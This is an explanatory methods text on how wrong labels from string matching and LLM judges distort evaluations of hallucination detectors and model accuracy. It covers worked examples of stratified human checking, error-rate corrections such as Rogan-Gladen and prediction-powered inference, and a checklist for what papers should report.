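A detector can still outperform other detectors after the labels change, even when its own score changes. *Reasoning Denoiser* (Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, 2026) proposes REDE, a method for detecting false answers from models that reason before they reply. REDE removes irrelevant and repetitive steps from the reasoning and passes the rest to a detector.

They normally used Qwen3-32B to label the answers. To test whether the choice of labeller mattered, they repeated the comparison with labels from ROUGE-L (again with a threshold of 0.3), BLEURT (a learned measure of similarity between texts) and a judge based on DeepSeek-R1. RACE and ARS are rival detectors designed for reasoning models. The figures are AUROC scores multiplied by 100.

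| Dataset | Labels | RACE | ARS | REDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | ROUGE-L | 85.8 | 93.6 | 95.1 |
| TruthfulQA | BLEURT | 86.2 | 90.2 | 92.8 |
| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek judge | 65.2 | 80.1 | 85.1 |
| MATH | ROUGE-L | 77.3 | 81.7 | 83.8 |
| MATH | BLEURT | 77.0 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| MATH | DeepSeek judge | 69.0 | 65.5 | 78.4 |

REDE came first every time, which is evidence that its lead does not depend on one judge. The scores were much less stable. On TruthfulQA, RACE scored about 21 points higher with BLEURT labels than with the DeepSeek judge's labels. On MATH, ARS scored higher than RACE with ROUGE-L and BLEURT labels but lower with the judge's.

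REDE's lead ranged from 0.3 to 9.4 points. The smallest lead, on MATH with BLEURT labels, is weak evidence that REDE is better, because its score on MATH had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across three runs in the paper's main experiments.

The comparison could also favour REDE because the version used here has a probe trained on correctness labels, while RACE and ARS need no such labels. The paper does not specify whether Fang and colleagues retrained the probe for each labelling method. If they did, the probe could have learned each method's labelling mistakes as well as the difference between true and false answers. With an unsupervised detector, REDE also beat RACE and ARS in the main experiments on Qwen3-8B's answers to the same two datasets, so supervision is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

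Testing a detector under several labelling methods takes little extra work, because the answers and the detector's scores can be reused. The test is most useful when the methods make different mistakes. ROUGE-L and BLEURT both compare an answer with a reference, and two judges may both be biased against unfamiliar wording. A detector could therefore lead under every method because of an error they share.

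### What a probe learns from wrong labels

Label errors affect the test results of both probes and detectors that need no training. They also affect what a probe learns, because it is trained on the labels.

Random label errors slow training but don't change its goal. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits a 2015 paper with showing that, with unlimited data, the classifier with the best AUROC on such labels also has the best AUROC on clean ones. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) notes that the errors can still harm learning when data are limited.

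Label errors increase the number of examples a probe needs, by an amount that depends on the same factor as before, 1 − c − d. In *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents*, the limit on how far a trained classifier falls short of the best one is divided by this factor. If that shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, a factor of 0.90 means the probe needs about 23% more examples than it would with correct labels to get the same guarantee. With Ministral's factor of at most 0.64, it would need at least 2.4 times as many as with correct labels.

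Systematic errors are worse, because more data make the probe better at predicting them. In the example where the pipeline rejected 20% of the long correct answers, a probe can predict the labels better by using length. The model's activations are likely to contain information about the answer's length and format, which may be easier to find than information about its truth.

A held-out test set does not reveal the problem if the same pipeline labelled both it and the training data. A probe that had learned only to recognise long answers would score 0.575 on the held-out labels and 0.5 against the truth. A researcher might report the 0.575 as a weak but genuine signal of falsehood. In a real study, the probe would probably learn to detect both length and falsehood, and the test score would not show how much came from length.

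A probe could learn to predict the pipeline's labelling errors even if it reads the activations before the answer begins, as the probes of Derogar Odolou and colleagues do. The wording of a question often indicates what kind of answer will follow. "Why" questions lead to longer and more varied answers than "who" questions, and the pipeline may wrongly reject more of those answers. The probe could then learn to predict wrong answers to "why" questions, whether or not the model answers them correctly.

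*Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) shows how a detector can pick up on format. Its classifiers predicted whether an answer was false using the probabilities of the answer's words and how often parts of the question and answer occurred in the model's training data, rather than activations.

One of their classifiers was a decision tree, which sorts answers by a series of yes-or-no tests, so its rules are easy to inspect. An early test separated 57 incorrect answers to questions from NQ-Open. Some of these, including the reply to a question asking when the Tower of London was finished, consisted only of "Q:", the marker that introduced each question in the prompt. The labels were right in these cases, but a rule that catches only malformed replies raises the classifier's accuracy without helping it recognise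 confident false answers. Easily recognised refusals can raise a detector's score in much the same way.

Zhang and colleagues also trained and tested their classifiers with two sets of labels, one from exact matching and the other from ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3. The general pattern was similar, but one signal depended on the labels. In CoQA, a dataset where most answers are short phrases from a given passage, the number of times the whole answer occurred in the training data was a strong sign of correctness under exact matching but a noticeably weaker one under ROUGE-L.

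Format could explain the difference. A short phrase is more likely than a full sentence to occur word for word in the training data and to match the reference exactly. An answer's frequency may therefore partly predict whether it is short enough to pass. The study did not test this explanation, and frequent phrases could also be more reliable for other reasons.

Wrong labels also affect the probabilities a probe reports. The hybrid method labels about 37% of Ministral's answers false, while human labellers put the figure at 24%. A probe trained on the hybrid labels would therefore overestimate how often the answers are false. Even if it ranked the answers well, it would give too many warnings at any fixed threshold, such as a 50% chance of being false.

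To check whether format might explain a probe's success, researchers can train a second classifier on the same labels, using only the answer's length, the type of question and whether the answer is a full sentence. If this classifier scores almost as well as the probe, the probe's score is poor evidence that the activations contain information about truth. Researchers can also compare answers of similar length and format, where these features help the probe much less.

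## Checking the labels against people and correcting for error

Researchers can use a small sample of human labels to estimate how often a pipeline mislabels answers and to correct the accuracy it reports. How much they learn depends on which answers they check.

### Sampling by group

Suppose the pipeline from the earlier 1,000-answer example labels 10,000 answers from the same model, and people have time to check 300. A random sample of 300 would include about 180 string matches, 90 answers that the judge rejected and only 30 that it accepted. Nearly all the string matches are right, so most of the work would confirm what the researcher already suspected. The judge's acceptances are wrong far more often, but 30 is too few to measure their error rate.

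It is better to treat these as three groups and check 100 answers from each. With the rates in that example, the researcher should expect roughly these results:

| Group | Answers | Checked | Wrong labels found | Estimated wrong labels in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String match accepted | 6,010 | 100 | 1 | 60 |
| Judge accepted | 987 | 100 | 15 | 148 |
| Judge rejected | 3,003 | 100 | 7 | 210 |

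The last column gives each group's error rate multiplied by its size. About 6,789 of the 6,997 accepted answers are correct, and another 210 correct answers were rejected. The model therefore got about 6,999 answers right, or 70.0%. The pipeline's sensitivity is 6,789/6,999, or 0.97, and its false-acceptance rate is 208/3,001, or 0.069.

The 300 checked answers include 109 incorrect ones, of which the pipeline accepted 16. Without this reweighting, the estimated false-acceptance rate would be 15%, more than twice the true rate, because the sample contains far too many answers that the judge accepted.

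The estimate of 70.0% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.0 points. Human labels on 300 random answers would give a margin of 5.2 points if the researcher ignored the pipeline's labels, but only 2.2 if they reweighted the sample by group. The choice of sample therefore makes little difference to the accuracy estimate here, but it matters much more for measuring the judge's errors. The estimate that 15% of the judge's acceptances are wrong has a margin of 7 points with 100 checks and 13 points with 30.

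The researcher can use the same sample to correct a detector's AUROC. Each checked string match stands for 60 answers, each judge acceptance for about 10 and each rejection for 30. The researcher can calculate AUROC from the human labels alone, weighting each pair of checked answers by the product of these numbers. This works even if the pipeline's errors are related to the detector's scores.

### The human check in *Inside-Out*

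When correct answers are rare, a random sample contains too few of them to be much use. Gekhman and colleagues would have found only about 16 correct answers in 1,000 random checks, so they instead labelled 540 answers that their judge had accepted and 540 that it had rejected. Each set contained 45 answers for each combination of three models and four question types. They assumed that all exact matches were correct.

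These are the figures for questions about whom someone is married to:

| Group | All answers | Checked | Correct in the sample | Estimated correct in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 669 | 0 | Not checked | 669 |
| Judge accepted | 2,887 | 135 | 129 | 2,757 |
| Judge rejected | 311,324 | 135 | 0 | 0 |

The pipeline accepted 3,556 answers, of which an estimated 3,426 were correct, so its precision was about 96%. The judge improved the labels, since exact match alone found only 669 of the 3,426 correct answers, a recall (sensitivity) of 19.5%.

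The paper also reports a recall of 100% for the pipeline, because the researchers found no correct answers among the 135 rejections they checked. If a share r of the rejections are wrong, the chance of finding none in n checks is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit of r ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. For this sample, the limit is about 2.2%, which would mean about 6,900 missed answers among the 311,324 rejections, about twice the 3,426 correct answers found.

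| Sample with no errors | Highest plausible error rate | Missed answers | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 rejections, spouse questions | 2.2% | 6,900 | 33% |
| 540 rejections, all four types | 0.56% | 1,700 | 66% |

These limits were calculated from the published counts and don't appear in the paper. The second row applies only if the judge makes mistakes equally often on all four types of question, which is doubtful. People often change their names when they marry, so the judge has more aliases to miss on spouse questions than on questions about record labels.

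Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the true recall is probably slightly below 100%, but they consider their check strong evidence that it is close. They may be right, because most of the rejected answers probably name someone else. However, their sample is too small to establish this. To show that recall was at least 95%, they would have needed to check about 5,200 rejections without finding an error. It would take less work to put rejected answers that share a surname with the reference in a separate group and check many of those.

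The uncertainty matters less for the study itself, which compared correct answers with incorrect ones. Even at the limit, only 2.2% of the answers labelled incorrect would actually be correct.

### The string matches need checking too

It is reasonable to assume that every match is right when a short answer equals the reference. The assumption is much riskier for substring matches in long answers, because any false matches then count as correct.

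A sample of 100 matches can reveal a serious problem but not a small one. If all 100 are right, up to 3% of the group could still be wrong, or 180 matched answers in the 10,000-answer example. It makes sense to split the group again, checking a few answers that equal a reference and many more that only contain one.

People checking answers should not see the pipeline's labels. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) showed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this makes annotators more likely to agree with the judge.

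### Correcting the reported accuracy

If researchers know a pipeline's error rates, they can work backwards from the reported accuracy to the true one. Let p be the true accuracy, S the sensitivity and F the false-acceptance rate. The reported accuracy r is then pS + (1 − p)F. Solving for p gives

p = (r − F) / (S − F)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and wrongly flag some healthy people. In the example with 1,000 answers, it gives (0.6997 − 0.069) / (0.97 − 0.069) = 0.70, the true accuracy. For the model with 900 correct answers, it corrects the reported 88.0% to 90%.

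Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this method to model judges and add a confidence interval. It takes account of both the limited number of questions and the limited number of human checks. If people have labelled m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers, and the pipeline has labelled n answers in all, the variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

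[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)²F(1 − F)/m₀ + p²S(1 − S)/m₁] / (S − F)²

With 1,000 answers in the example and human labels for 100 correct and 100 incorrect ones, the 95% margin of error is 4.4 points, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary confidence interval. The variance formula above assumes that people checked random samples of the correct and incorrect answers, so a sample drawn by group needs its own calculation.

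The bootstrap can give an interval for a more complicated sample by repeating the whole calculation on thousands of random resamples of the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it for a judge that had correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Each of the 10,000 rounds resampled the papers under review and drew new error rates for the judge, so the final interval reflected uncertainty about both.

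The correction can give impossible results when the error rates come from too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three human labels for films outside the catalogue being tested, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were below zero. The correction also cannot recover cases that a judge never reports. In one batch in *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge flagged no faults, although people confirmed 23, and the corrected estimate was no higher than zero.

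If people find no wrong rejections in a sample, entering a sensitivity of 100% treats an estimate as a known value. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one right and one wrong verdict to each count before they calculate the interval. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used a Bayesian calculation for the same purpose. With only 48 human labels for each of the two conditions it compared, its interval for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points.

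### Why one model's error rates may not suit another

It is tempting to measure the error rates once and use them for every model, since this saves a great deal of human labelling. But it fails if the pipeline treats the models differently. The wordier model in the earlier example has the same true accuracy, 70%, but the pipeline's sensitivity is 0.92 for its answers instead of 0.97. Its reported accuracy is 66.5%. Correcting this with the first model's rates gives

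(0.665 − 0.069) / (0.97 − 0.069) = 0.661

so the correction moves the figure further from the truth. It also widens the false gap between the models from 3.5 to 3.9 points. With the wordier model's own sensitivity, the same formula gives 70%.

The damage is far greater with a poor judge, because S − F, known as Youden's J, is then small. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mistake in the rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, which have known answers. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was only 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen2.5's, compared with 0.90 in the example above. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen:

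| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | +4.8 | |
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Using shared rates made a bad estimate much worse and made it seem certain that Gemma was behind. Using separate rates removed this false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

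Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the values differ. But similar values are not enough to justify using shared error rates. On the mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet correcting with shared rates put Gemma 5.7 or 8.9 points behind, depending on the judge, when it was actually 0.3 points ahead.

### Prediction-powered inference

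Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It measures how far the pipeline's accuracy is from human judgement on a sample, then removes that difference from the full result. No estimates of sensitivity or false acceptances are needed. For 10,000 answers from the wordier model, the steps are:

1. Run the pipeline on all the answers. It reports an accuracy of 66.5%.
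2. Have people label a random 200 of them.
3. Compare the two sets of labels. Suppose people find 11 wrong rejections and 4 wrong acceptances. The pipeline's accuracy on the sample is then 7/200, or 3.5 points, too low.
4. Add 3.5 points to the reported accuracy, which gives 70.0%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate. If e is the share of labels that are wrong and b is the pipeline's bias, here −0.035, then for n answers with only pipeline labels and m with human labels it is

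r(1 − r)/n + (e − b²)/m

The margin of error in the example is 3.9 points. Rogan and Gladen's correction would give about 4.5 points with the same labels, and human labels alone would give 6.4. Errors widen the margin even if they cancel out, because e includes both kinds of error.

A poor judge can make this estimate less precise than human labels alone. A later version, PPI++, avoids the problem by giving the pipeline's labels a weight λ:

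estimate = human accuracy on the sample + λ × (pipeline accuracy on all answers − pipeline accuracy on the sample)

This is essentially the original method when λ = 1, and it leaves out the pipeline when λ = 0. Researchers choose the value that gives the smallest variance, so a bad judge has little influence. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 missed the true value.

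Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, extend the method to sampling by group. They expect the largest gains when the automatic labeller is more accurate on some groups than others, which is very likely in a hybrid pipeline. With the three groups used here, every answer in a group has the same pipeline label, so the pipeline terms cancel, leaving only the human results, weighted by group size. The first example used this reweighting to get 70.0%.

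Chen and colleagues prefer prediction-powered inference because they prove that it has a smaller variance than Rogan and Gladen's correction in large samples. Their proof assumes that the human-labelled answers are a random sample of the data. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan and Gladen's correction because they consider human labels collected earlier, from data with a different share of correct answers. With such labels, prediction-powered inference is biased, but Rogan and Gladen's correction is not, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

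Fiedler's results show that this condition is hard to rely on when the old labels come from another model. For a new evaluation, it is safer to draw a fresh sample of each model's answers and use prediction-powered inference or reweighting by group. Rogan and Gladen's correction is more useful when the answering model stays the same but the questions get harder or easier, although harder questions may change the error rates too.

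### What kappa adds to raw agreement

Raw agreement is misleading when most answers belong to one class. On the spouse questions in *Inside-Out*, exact match gave the right label to 99.1% of the answers, even though it missed four-fifths of the correct ones. Labelling every answer incorrect would have given the right label to 98.9%.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for this in the same way as Scott's π, except that it doesn't average the two shares of accepted answers when calculating chance agreement. If people accept a share u of the answers and the pipeline accepts a share v, the agreement expected by chance is

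C = uv + (1 − u)(1 − v)

For the spouse questions, the estimated counts give a kappa of 0.32 for exact match and 0.98 for the full pipeline, assuming no missed answers among the rejections. Labelling every answer as incorrect gives a kappa of 0.

But kappa also depends on how many answers are correct. The pipeline in the 1,000-answer example has a kappa of 0.90 when the answering model gets 70% right. With the same sensitivity and false-acceptance rate, kappa falls to 0.53 for a model that gets 98% right, while Youden's J stays at 0.90. A low kappa can therefore reflect a strong answering model rather than a worse pipeline.

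Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. Dassen and colleagues reported an average kappa of 0.68 for their judge, combining 0.64 for one answering model and 0.71 for the other, from 50 judgements each. If those judgements had the same mix of labels as the full data, the margin of error for each figure would be roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Researchers also can't use kappa to correct an accuracy figure, because it combines wrong acceptances and wrong rejections in a single number.

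### How many human labels are enough

To estimate a share q with a 95% margin of error h, a researcher needs about 3.84q(1 − q)/h² labels from the relevant group.

| Share of labels that are right | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 246 | 1,537 |
| 90% | 139 | 865 |
| 95% | 73 | 457 |

The rule of three gives the number of checks needed to show that errors are rare. Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes 300 checks without an error, and ruling out a rate above 5% takes 60.

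The total grows quickly because each model needs its own sample. A margin of 5 points around 90% in all three groups would take 417 labels per model, or 2,919 for seven models. Estimating overall accuracy takes fewer, because errors in a small group have little effect on it. In the first example, 100 labels per group were enough for a margin of 2.0 points.

Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labels can give an interval less than 10 points wide in one setting, but this is not a general rule. In that setting, the judge accepts 30% of incorrect answers and the reported accuracy is also 30%, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. With the same judge and a reported accuracy of 50%, their variance formula requires about 880 labels for an interval that narrow. They suggest a pilot of about 10 correct and 10 incorrect answers, then using the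 rough error rates to decide how many more of each to label. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides an R package for planning studies that use that method.

Human labels alone sometimes give a better estimate than the correction does. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that, when a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone, even at the most favourable accuracy. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies, was good enough. Comparing short answers with a reference is easier, and the pipeline in the example is well above the threshold.

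When two models have close scores, researchers can also count how many labels would have to change to erase the gap. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, changing seven of 600 labels would have erased one of the gaps. If the human sample suggests that dozens of labels are wrong, researchers should not use a gap that small to decide which model is better.

### What a paper should report

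Readers cannot tell from a phrase such as "near-perfect agreement" in *Grad Detect* how many errors of each kind to expect. Fiedler's checklist includes the judge's sensitivity and specificity, confidence intervals, and a statement of whether different models shared the same error rates. The checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) starts with whether the judge graded other models' outputs or annotated other text.

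For hybrid labelling, a paper should give:

- the match rule, including the normalisation steps, whether matches are exact or substring, and which part of the output the program searches
- the judge's exact version, settings and full prompt, with the rules for partial answers, hedges and refusals
- the number of answers in each group (matched, accepted by the judge and rejected by the judge), separately for each model
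- the number of answers people checked in each group, how they were chosen, and whether the annotators could see the pipeline's labels
- the errors found in each group for each model, as counts, so that readers can calculate their own limits when there are none
- the reported and corrected accuracy, with the correction method and an interval that includes the uncertainty from the human sample
- the number of answers dropped for each model, and whether the reason was a refusal, an invalid verdict or a faulty reference

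Most of this fits in one small table per model. If the researchers also release the answers with both sets of labels, others can apply a different rule for refusals or test a new judge without repeating the human labelling.
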